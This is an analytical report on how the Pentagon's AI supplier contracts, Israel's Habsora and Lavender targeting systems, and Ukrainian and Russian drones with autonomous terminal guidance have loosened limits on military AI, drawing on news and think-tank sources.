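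| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans, even if lawful | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Bought personal data | Covered if it amounts to mass surveillance | Named explicitly where the tracking is deliberate |
| High-stakes automated decisions | No exception | Not where the same rules require a human to approve |
| Monitoring | The company cannot see prompts or risk scores | The company runs and updates its own filters |

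OpenAI's weapons ban applies only where existing rules require human control. A weapon that picks its own targets could satisfy the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and so fall outside the ban. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026) quotes Altman summarizing the principle as "human responsibility for the use of force". A commander who launches such a weapon can be responsible for it without approving each strike.

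OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this. The requirement for rigorous testing cites the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, but the ban refers to "Department policy" with no date. The dated reference still has some value because the directive's waivers do not cover testing.

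The first version of OpenAI's surveillance language cited the Fourth Amendment, the National Security Act of 1947, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence work. These authorities leave room for the purchases of location data that worried Anthropic. After criticism, OpenAI published new language on 2 March that bans "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with commercially acquired data.

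This clause is wider than Anthropic's exception because it is not confined to mass surveillance, so it should protect a single person. Unlike Anthropic's, though, it covers only intentional surveillance. An analyst who maps a foreign suspect's contacts and sweeps in thousands of Americans could say that the tracking was not deliberate. A government lawyer might also argue that the opening phrase, "consistent with applicable laws", allows any lawful surveillance. Neither company's terms protect foreigners.

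OpenAI added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. It already had other military customers, including US Cyber Command, which gave it a $3.5 million contract, according to the newsletter writer Jack Poulson.

**Cloud-only deployment.** The model runs on central servers and not on "edge devices", such as a computer inside a drone. OpenAI argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on board. That is reasonable when an enemy is jamming a drone's radio link, but while a link works, a model on a server could send targets to a weapon. It could also propose targets for an officer to approve, which the published terms allow. The Pentagon gives up little by accepting this limit for now, because today's large language models are too big and slow to run on a drone.

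**Staff and filters.** OpenAI promises that engineers with security clearances will help the government and that its safety researchers will stay "in the loop", but the published clauses do not include a power for either group to stop a use. The filters are more significant, because OpenAI claims "full discretion" over them and says they will let it check independently that nobody crosses its red lines. Anthropic had no comparable way to enforce its own limits on Claude Gov.

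If OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted more technical control from OpenAI than Anthropic's two exceptions would have imposed. This is odd, because the department said it feared a supplier might interfere during an operation. It probably accepted OpenAI's terms because OpenAI conceded the principle of "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic asked for written exceptions to it. This would fit the view that the department cared most about who sets the rules.

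Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's description of its contract. In March The Intercept (2026) objected that OpenAI had released only snippets, and any assurance in them could be qualified elsewhere in the contract. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet formally signed the new surveillance language. In September, OpenAI's spokesperson told The Intercept that "our signed agreement" contained all three red lines.

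OpenAI also describes its limits more strictly than the published contract does. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes principles from July under which OpenAI's contracts allow "no use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". The quoted wording omits the contract's condition about existing rules. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses.

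### What xAI and Google accepted

xAI has published no terms. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that it had agreed to "all lawful use" of its Grok model on classified systems, and nothing public suggests that it asked for exceptions.

More is known about Google's deal, mainly from leaks to the news site The Information in late April. The deal allows the department to use Google's Gemini models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system "should not be used for" mass surveillance inside the United States, or for autonomous weapons without proper human oversight and control. That wording may not be binding, because contracts normally use "shall not" to create a duty. According to Tom's Hardware, another clause denies Google any right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making".

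Earlier in April, Google and the Department of War had discussed firmer wording. ExecutiveGov's *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (2026) describes a draft that would have barred the use of Gemini in autonomous weapons without a human in the loop.

Google must also help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. In the example above, Google would therefore have to help if the department asked for the looser threshold or for minimal refusals. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, compares the two companies' contracts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). In his reading, OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the department would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and Google's has no such guarantee. He cautioned that OpenAI had published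 a smaller part of its contract.

Google's public position sounds much like OpenAI's. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) said the company remained committed to the consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. In February, after an internal ethics review, Google also left a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. A company can still decline to build a weapon after giving up control over how a customer uses its general-purpose model.

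### The classified-network agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced a wider group of suppliers for classified work. Financial Radars' *After Rift With Anthropic, DOD Signs With 7 New AI Firms* (2026), which draws on the Wall Street Journal, lists OpenAI, Google, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection AI. The agreements cover systems at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the department's categories for networks that hold classified information. Nolan reports that Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia accepted lawful-use terms similar to OpenAI's and xAI's.

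SiliconANGLE (2026) could not determine which products the new contracts cover. Nvidia, best known for chips, also publishes open-weight language models, and the department could remove those models' refusals itself. The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said of the Google deal that he wanted to avoid depending on a single vendor.

### How one seller's acceptance weakens another's refusal

A company that refuses to supply AI for some use prevents that use only if every adequate competitor also refuses. Suppose each of four suppliers has an 80% chance of refusing, and they decide independently. The chance that all four refuse is then 41% (0.8⁴). With eight suppliers it falls to 17%, even though each company is as likely to refuse as before.

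The companies watch each other, which probably makes a united refusal harder to sustain. When xAI signed, a source told Axios that OpenAI and the Pentagon were "not close to getting a deal". The Pentagon was speeding up its talks with OpenAI and Google because it expected to lose Anthropic, and officials insisted that both companies would have to allow their models to be used for all lawful purposes. OpenAI signed four days later, in a deal that Altman called "definitely rushed". OpenAI explains the timing differently, saying that it had stayed out of classified work until its safeguards were ready and wanted to calm the conflict between the government and AI companies.

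By April, Google could cite OpenAI and xAI as precedents. It said it was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies supplying national security agencies, in a statement quoted in Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). The designation of Anthropic had also shown what might happen to a company that refused.

OpenAI asked the government to offer every AI company the same terms it had agreed to with OpenAI. If they had all insisted on those terms, none would have lost business by keeping them. Google's terms were weaker, either because the department did not offer it OpenAI's terms or because Google did not insist on them.

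A developer's refusal to allow military use can also fail if another company supplies its models. OpenAI's policy still banned military use in 2023, but TechRadar reports, citing OpenAI employees, that the Pentagon was already using its models through Microsoft, which had its own licence and different rules.

### Employees, reputation and scarce models

In 2017 and 2018, Google helped the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage as part of targeting. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work and several resigned, so Google decided not to renew the contract. It then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

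The Pentagon continued the work without Google. By July 2025, its AI office listed the Maven Smart System among the platforms through which staff could use new AI models. Google had dropped its pledge that February. The newsletter Memorandum quotes the company's explanation that there was "a global competition taking place for AI leadership". Google cited rivalry to justify having fewer limits, much as the Pentagon does, though Google was also competing for the Pentagon's business.

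Google employees tried again in 2026 to stop a Pentagon AI deal. The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* says the news broke hours after more than 560 of them had published a letter urging the chief executive to refuse it. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures, but Google kept the deal. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened workers' bargaining power and that organising had become harder because the company had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Some staff had not heard of the deal.

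Customers had more effect on OpenAI. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports that uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by nearly 300% after the announcement, while downloads of Claude increased. At least one senior employee resigned. Altman apologised for a deal that looked "sloppy and opportunistic", and the language on purchased data followed within three days of the original announcement. The timing suggests that bad publicity can tighten a contract. It works only while people are paying attention, and it works best on a company with millions of consumers who can switch easily. Google's more permissive deal drew less scrutiny two months later.

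A supplier whose model nobody can match has a different kind of leverage. Until February 2026, Claude was the only such model on the military's most sensitive systems, and defence officials admitted that replacing it would be very difficult. DIGIT, citing Reuters, reported that one staffer expected the change to take months and that an IT contractor found Grok's answers inconsistent. The lack of a comparable model delayed Anthropic's removal, but the company still did not get the two exceptions. About eight months after the designation, a spokesperson said in MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* that the department had stopped using the company's products. Seven other suppliers are now cleared for classified work, so the next company to refuse a term would probably be quicker to replace.

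## Israel's targeting systems before and after October 2023

The Pentagon and its suppliers argued for months about contract wording, but the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) loosened its targeting limits within hours of the Hamas-led attack on southern Israel on 7 October 2023. The gunmen killed about 1,200 people and took more than 250 hostages. The IDF had already used AI to find targets in Gaza in 2021, so the buyer and much of the technology stayed the same while the threat changed. This makes it a good case for testing whether buyers loosen limits when a threat grows. The evidence is somewhat weak, because most of it comes from anonymous Israeli officers and the military denies much of what they say.

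### From data to a strike

Habsora, Hebrew for "the Gospel", proposes buildings and other objects as targets. The IDF's official account (2024, last updated October 2026) describes a tool that combines data from separate sources and suggests which objects are more likely to be linked to an armed group. An analyst must then examine the suggestion and the intelligence behind it, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. An operational commander weighs the military gain against the expected harm to civilians and decides whether to strike.

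The Israeli military set up a targets division with hundreds of staff in 2019 and first used its Habsora targeting system in an operation in May 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the system produced 100 new targets a day during that operation, compared with the 50 a year the army had at times produced for Gaza. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, quotes his remarks.

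According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024), which draws on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war, engineers trained the Lavender system on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The system then searched for those members' characteristics among most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. The commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, had described a similar machine in a 2021 book. His examples of suspicious features included sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant and changing phones every few months.

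Officers chose a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. Another program, called "Where's Daddy?", tracked these people's phones and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. The air force then bombed the homes, usually at night.

The officers and the military disagree about most of the steps between a score and a bomb:

| Subject | What officers told +972 Magazine | The military's position |
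|---|---|---|
| Lavender's output | It marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | It is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Errors | About 10% of the people it marked were not militants | The tools reduce the risk of error (the military gives no rate) |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, to check that the target was a man | An analyst examines every target independently |
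| Accepted civilian deaths | Up to 15 or 20 for a junior militant, and more than 100 for some commanders | Commanders assess each strike separately and reject excessive harm |

Some of these claims have better support than others. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the figure of 20 seconds comes from one officer describing their own practice. The limit of 20 civilians has the strongest support. The New York Times reported it separately in December 2024 after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, according to GMA Network's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*.

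Part of the dispute is about words. The military told the Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database", in a reply quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024). Yet in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software, which he did not call Lavender, that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants, with officers setting the threshold. The military also said in November 2023 that Habsora used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but now says that its tools cannot generate targets on their own. Both statements can be true if "target" meant a proposed target in 2023 and means an approved one now.

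The official account also describes rules rather than the practice the officers describe. The IDF says the regulations in force do not allow technology, however accurate, to replace people in identifying targets. It does not say how long an analyst must spend on each case, or whether commanders relaxed any of these requirements in October 2023.

### What the 90% figure measured

The officers said Lavender was only an auxiliary tool at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and found that 90% had a link to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

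If the rate in the sample held for all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them were not militants. Staff drew the sample from the software's actual output, so it avoided the flaw in the earlier example of the building model, whose acceptance test used an unrealistic mix of buildings.

But the result applied only to the threshold in use at the time. One senior officer said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days when it didn't have enough targets. To illustrate the effect with invented figures, suppose a high threshold marks 20,000 people, 90% of them militants, and a lower one adds 10,000 more, 60% of them militants. The share of militants among those marked falls to 80%, and the number of people wrongly marked triples from 2,000 to 6,000. The army would keep quoting 90% unless someone repeated the check at the lower threshold.

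The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included civil defence workers and employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry. This made the software more likely to mark civilians with similar phone records. It also mistook people for militants when they shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. Checking that the target was male did not catch these mistakes when the target was a civilian man.

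At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 people in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour each. An officer who defended the method argued that in war there was no time to investigate every junior militant. Another trusted the statistics more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". Grieving analysts may well make more mistakes than software, but the argument needs a comparison with human analysts' error rate, which the officers did not give. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, judged that the military had used the tools more for speed than for accuracy.

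### Rules for officers and requirements on software

The Israeli army loosened two sets of limits after the October 2023 attack. One set applied to commanders rather than to software, and covered whom they could attack at home, how many bystanders they could kill and who had to approve. In earlier wars, according to +972 Magazine's sources, the army bombed militants at home only if they were senior, and accepted no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking ones. Immediately after the attack, it let mid-ranking officers order strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians, including strikes on ordinary fighters at home with their families.

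The Israeli military also removed a daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger, and on a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew might kill as many as 100 civilians, according to a wire report in Country News on the New York Times's findings. The Forward reported that the military confirmed changing its rules of engagement but told the Times that its methods had remained lawful. The military added that Hamas places itself among civilians. +972 Magazine's sources agreed, but said the army also chose to strike suspected militants in homes where there was no military activity.

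The other set of limits, on the software, covered how accurate it had to be, how staff defined a militant and how much evidence an analyst had to see. According to the officers, the army relaxed these about two weeks later. The wider definition of a legitimate target came first and created the demand for automation, because analysts could investigate a few dozen senior commanders by hand but not tens of thousands of fighters.

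The two sets of limits also protect different people. Better software would have spared men whom Lavender wrongly marked, but not the family of a man it marked correctly. The limit on civilian deaths protected both, and if the army had kept the old limit of zero for junior militants, a wrong score would seldom have led it to bomb an occupied house. For bystanders, then, the rules for commanders probably mattered more than Lavender's accuracy. Officers said they used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones, which made things worse by destroying whole buildings.

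*Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, from the conflict monitor Airwars, says the New York Times used the monitor's count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people to show the effect of the looser rules. The count does not show which of those strikes began with a software recommendation.

How long the loosest practice lasted is also unclear. One officer said that the limit fell from 15 civilians to five after a week and then rose again. Another said the army bombed junior militants on a massive scale only for the first week or two. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the army approved Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. By April 2024, sources said the army had stopped mass-producing such targets, partly because of American pressure.

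No court has yet ruled on how thoroughly officers had to check the software's recommendations. The International Court of Justice opened proceedings on South Africa's genocide case against Israel in January 2024, according to Suchman's essay for the AI Now Institute. Israel says it is acting in self-defence. The case concerns Israel's operations in Gaza generally, so the judges could decide it without saying how long an officer must spend on a machine's recommendation. Human Rights Watch sent Israel's military detailed questions about its digital tools in May 2024 and had received no answer when it published *Gaza* some months later.

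### The Nimbus contract

Israel's government has also limited what its suppliers can do. In 2021 it signed a cloud-computing contract known as Project Nimbus with Google and Amazon. The Guardian later reported on leaked documents about the contract's terms, and an extract published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre says the companies may not restrict how government agencies, security services and military units use their services. The Jerusalem Post reported that the companies cannot suspend or revoke access even if Israel breaches their terms of use.

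The contract reportedly also requires the companies to warn Israel secretly when they give its data to a foreign court or investigator, by making a payment whose amount identifies the country. If the law prevents even that, they must pay 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, according to Globes' *Amazon, Google communicate with Israeli gov't through secret code*. Both companies deny evading any legal obligation.

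These terms go further than the Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause in one respect, because they reportedly remove the main penalty a seller can impose when a buyer breaches its usage policy. Google or Amazon could still object or decline to sign another contract. The documents show how much influence the companies gave up before the war, but they are not evidence that Habsora or Lavender ran on the companies' servers.

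### Microsoft's withdrawal of services

Microsoft, which is not part of Nimbus, sold to Israel's defence ministry on its standard terms. In May 2025, after complaints from employees, Microsoft (2025) said that internal and external reviews found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud or AI services to harm people in Gaza, but conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own machines.

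On 6 August the Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had been storing recordings of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Intelligence sources told the newspaper that officers had used the calls to prepare air strikes, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. The archive reportedly held 11,500 terabytes, or about 200 million hours of audio, most of it stored in the Netherlands. The figure in hours appears to have been calculated from the one in terabytes, and The Decoder says it was unclear whether all the data belonged to Unit 8200.

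Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry. Reviewers had found evidence in Microsoft's business records that supported parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. They did not open the ministry's files, and Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information the company could not obtain. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

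A cloud supplier runs the servers and can switch off a customer's account, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov. But Microsoft acted only after journalists had told it where to look, about three years after the storage reportedly began. By then Unit 8200 had apparently moved the data out of the Netherlands, within days of the August article, and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud, according to a Guardian extract from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

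JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties* reported in May 2026 that the ministry had since moved some other defence systems to Amazon and Google, and that the Israeli press expected it to renew its main Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. If the leaked Nimbus terms are accurate and cover that work, Microsoft's decision pushed Israel towards suppliers that cannot withdraw services as it did. The withdrawal took up some of the military's time and money, and may have left it with fewer limits than before.

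European law gave Microsoft another reason to act because the data was stored on servers in the European Union. Tech Times' *Microsoft Removes Israel General Manager After Azure Stored 200 Million Hours* (2026) says Ireland's data regulator received a formal complaint. The head of Microsoft Israel left in May 2026 after an internal investigation into whether his office had been open with headquarters. The company then completed its outside review and announced an anonymous reporting channel for staff and stricter checks on deals with security agencies. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that nobody had examined the data the military stored, so the review could not establish how the military had used it.

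### Threat, doctrine, command pressure and available tools

If having the tools were enough to loosen the limits, the change should have come in 2021, when Habsora entered service. The number of targets the army attacked in Gaza, as collected by +972 Magazine, suggests otherwise:

| Operation | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–09 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
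| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 (Habsora in use) | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

Israel struck fewer targets a day in 2021 than in 2012, before Habsora existed. The rate was highest in the first five days of the 2023 war, at about 537 a day, before the reported approval of Lavender's lists. The military classed half of those early targets as "power targets", meaning high-rises and public buildings. Automation probably did more to sustain the pace than to raise it. Intelligence sources said the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it had not run out after nearly two months, though a broader definition of a target would also have lengthened the list.

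Existing doctrine partly explains the choice of targets. After the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israeli commanders developed the Dahiya doctrine, which calls for overwhelming force against civilian infrastructure to deter armed groups. The army systematically bombed family homes in 2014 and attacked high-rises in 2014, 2018 and 2021, but its procedures at the time required it to evacuate the high-rises first. In 2023 an air force chief confirmed that the air force no longer fired small warning strikes at roofs "where there is an enemy", because the practice was meant for limited rounds of fighting, not war. Doctrine had not changed in October 2023, so it cannot explain why the army suddenly accepted so many more civilian deaths.

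The effect of command pressure is harder to separate from that of the threat. One officer recalled superiors shouting "Bring us more targets", and staff in the targets division said the army judged them by how many they produced. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the home-tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Several sources spoke of revenge, or of leaders who wanted an image of victory after failing to prevent the October 2023 attack. One called the junior militants "garbage targets". An army that cared only about protecting itself would have had less reason to use bombs on them, so fear of Hamas does not fully explain the army's conduct.

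Still, threat is the explanation that best fits the timing, since the main rules changed within hours of the attack. But threat doesn't always lead an army to loosen its limits. In 2002, during a Palestinian uprising in which suicide bombers were killing Israeli civilians, the air force killed a Hamas leader along with 16 other people, 11 of them children. After criticism in Israel and abroad, it used a much smaller bomb on a meeting of Hamas leaders in 2003, even though the threat was still serious, which let them escape. In 2023 the shock was far greater, and the officers described a public frustrated that the army was not attacking enough.

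The race models fit this case poorly, because Hamas was not competing with Israel to develop AI, and the models predict that a buyer with such a large technical lead would keep more of its limits than Israel did. They better explain the reduction in supervision. The army reportedly stopped most checks once its sample showed that Lavender was usually right, and the models predict that a buyer under threat will supervise a system less as it becomes more reliable.

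None of this explains the Nimbus terms, which Israel obtained two years before the attack. Officials worried then that foreign courts and investigators might obtain Israeli data, and they could bargain calmly with companies that wanted the contract.

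## Ukraine and Russia: buying autonomy during a war

Israel's army loosened its targeting rules within hours of an attack. Ukraine and Russia have moved more gradually, over more than four years of war. Much of the pressure has come from radio jamming, which cuts the link between a drone and its pilot. Both armies value software that can finish an attack without that link. Such software also lengthens the time between the last human decision and the explosion.

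### Jamming and terminal guidance

Many of the small attack drones at the front are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching live video from an onboard camera. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on dozens of interviews, explains why they often miss. Russian units protect valuable equipment with portable jammers that drown out radio signals within 200 to 300 metres, so the pilot loses control just before impact. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukraine's own jammers sometimes interfere with its drones. The video can arrive two or three seconds late, and a lorry travelling at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres in that time.

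Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and locks on. A small onboard computer then follows the target from one camera image to the next and corrects the drone's course. If the pilot locks on from 500 metres away, a jammer with a range of 300 metres cuts the link only after the drone can already steer itself. With a widely used Ukrainian module called VGI-9, the pilot can still adjust the aim slightly after locking on, while the link lasts.

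The reported gains are large:

| Type of attack | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions, no terminal guidance | 10–15% |
| Highly skilled pilots, no terminal guidance | 30–50% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

At 10–15%, a unit uses about seven to ten drones for each success, and at 70–80% it uses fewer than two.

These figures are estimates from soldiers, officials and the manufacturers that sell the software, not results from a trial in which the same pilots attacked the same kinds of target with and without it. For a highly skilled pilot, they imply an improvement of only 1.4 to 2.7 times. An attack counts as a success if the drone lands within a "reasonable radius", even if it hits a tank without disabling it. None of the figures measures how often a drone hit the wrong thing.

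Soldiers' accounts of how well the software works differ. In *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Reuters, 2025), a pilot says his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away without it. A soldier whose unit had tested such systems told Euromaidan Press that they were "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. This criticism may be out of date, because the newsletter Trench Art reports that the software became widespread on FPV drones only in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

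An army can avoid jamming without autonomy by flying drones on fibre-optic cable. The cable carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam and a person stays in control until impact. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that Russia had expanded this method and that it worked far better than AI targeting. But the cable is heavy, which reduces the drone's explosive load and flying time. An army that chooses autonomous software over cable is therefore partly trading human control for range and payload.

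### How Ukraine buys drones

Before the Ukrainian army simplified its procedures, approving one or two drones could take up to two years, according to a former defence minister quoted in Egypt Independent's *Ukraine’s army says its drone approval process has been streamlined*. In October 2023 the government approved new models within days, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Days instead of months* (2023). The threat explains the faster approvals well, since jammers would have gone through several generations during a two-year procedure.

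The main administrative step is codification, which gives a product an official specification and stock number. Under rules adopted on 2 March 2026, a company no longer needs the state to confirm an urgent need for its product first, according to *Ukraine simplifies the codification of military products*, a summary by the law firm Sayenko Kharenko. The company still has to register the product. According to dev.ua, the ministry has built the codification service into the online portal of Brave1, a government programme that invests in defence technology companies, so the company can apply there.

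Quality control has also become lighter. When the state buys a drone, it accepts the manufacturer's quality certificate without further inspection, according to *Ministry of Defence changes approach to codification and speeds up arms procurement*. The manufacturer remains fully responsible for quality. Relying on the manufacturer may work for motors and batteries, because soldiers soon notice a drone that won't fly. They are much less likely to notice that its software sometimes mistakes a civilian van for a military one, especially if the link fails before impact.

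Military units can also buy drones, jamming equipment and parts directly, as UNN's *Government simplified the procedure for purchasing drones and EW for the front* describes. These purchases need much less central approval, so the people who will use the equipment decide more for themselves. They know which drones work against this month's jammers, but they lack the time and test ranges to measure recognition errors.

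Ukraine also rewards units that submit video of confirmed hits with points, which they can exchange for more equipment through Brave1's online market. Checking the video helps prevent false claims, but it happens after the strike and mainly shows whether the drone hit something. A unit with better guidance software scores more hits and can use the points to get more of that software, so the scheme encourages autonomy without requiring it.

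The market has grown quickly under these rules. In the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence streamlines weapons codification*, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister, said that the country had seven drone manufacturers when the full-scale invasion began and more than 500 by the time of his statement. This growth gives Ukraine a large supply of weapons but also many companies to supervise. Ukraine is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must review new weapons under Article 36 however fast it registers them.

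### Ukraine's rule on human control

The Ukrainian defence ministry's rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify targets in the final stages of an interception, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, an August 2026 article from the state-backed Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. But the article also says Ukraine has no official policy on deploying AI-driven autonomous weapons, and CSIS found no definition of "autonomous weapons system" in Ukrainian law or policy. Without a definition, a manufacturer and an inspector could disagree about whether the ban covers a particular drone.

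Jamming makes the rule even harder to apply, because a person who has lost the link cannot verify anything in the final seconds. The rule fits drones with terminal guidance only if it means that the person verifies the target when locking on and that everything afterward happens without supervision.

Two systems in use work this way. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of the Lupynis TFL-1, an FPV drone that dozens of Ukrainian units already use. The pilot locked onto a moving car and let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car. Its software takes over for the last 500 metres. A member of the manufacturer's test team said humans select the target.

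VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes a real attack with another drone, the Bumblebee. Jamming had already stopped two pilots from hitting a warehouse near the Russian border. The Bumblebee's navigator compared the camera image with a digital map to confirm the building, and the pilot switched on the software. The drone then lost its link but still hit the warehouse wall. The manufacturer's documents recorded more than 1,000 combat flights by spring 2025.

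Drones with AI features were rare at first. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, told New Scientist about a 2024 test in which ten quadcopters attacked Russian positions near Bakhmut with no link to an operator. Their makers had set them to attack everything they saw, and they reportedly hit two soldiers and a truck. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. The claim rests on his word, and it is unclear who approved the test or which rules applied. According to Small Wars Journal, he is now building a battery of 64 interceptor drones that needs a person only at the last step.

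Ukrainian leaders want more autonomy but also fear it. Antena 3's *Războiul viitorului* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Fedorov gave partners access to millions of labelled combat images for training AI and called autonomy the future of war. He has since left the ministry, but YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that he wants robots to capture a Russian position within a year, without infantry. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions as early as 2027.

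Much of Ukraine's current restraint seems to come from the technology's weaknesses. CSIS found that sensors failed in bad weather and that software struggled with fast or camouflaged targets. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, one expert warned that a drone flying 200 kilometres alone could make an error and threaten friendly troops or civilians. Better software would weaken these reasons for keeping a person involved. If Ukraine still wanted a limit, it would need an ethical one, and its published policy does not clearly contain one.

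### What recovered Russian drones show

Most of what outsiders know about Russian autonomy comes from wreckage that Ukrainian specialists have examined, and from the study by Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*. The evidence varies a lot between systems:

| Russian system | Reported autonomy | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Molniya | Follows a target that the operator has locked onto | Consistent with its simple design and mass use |
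| Lancet | Steers itself through the final approach | Ukrainian specialists think a person was steering in the strike footage they studied |
| Grom with a swarm of small drones | Shares out tasks within the group | Company presentations only |
| V2U | Searches for and selects targets | Recovered hardware and software, examined mainly by Ukrainians |

The Molniya drone is the most useful example of how Russia buys. Volunteers and civilian engineers developed it in small workshops, and the state paid for mass production after it had proved effective in combat. Its software tracks a moving object that stands out from the background but does not distinguish a tank from a bus. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet. In September 2025 Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the later Molniya-2 and 400 Lancets. Russia evidently preferred cheap software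 that was good enough. However, combat is a poor test of danger to civilians, because the army buying the drone suffers little from its mistakes in a Ukrainian town.

The V2U is much more autonomous. Ukraine's military intelligence says the drone can search for and select targets on its own, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that it has been used in groups of two to about six. Drones recovered in June and July 2025 contained mobile-phone modems. Those recovered in October and November could not communicate with an operator, but they still carried a computer able to run image-recognition software. Bondar concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system.

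To know whether a drone chose its own target, investigators need its software. A missing modem shows only that nobody was steering the drone, which is also true of a missile flying to fixed coordinates. Investigators obtained some software after a drone exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians, one of them a 19-year-old student.

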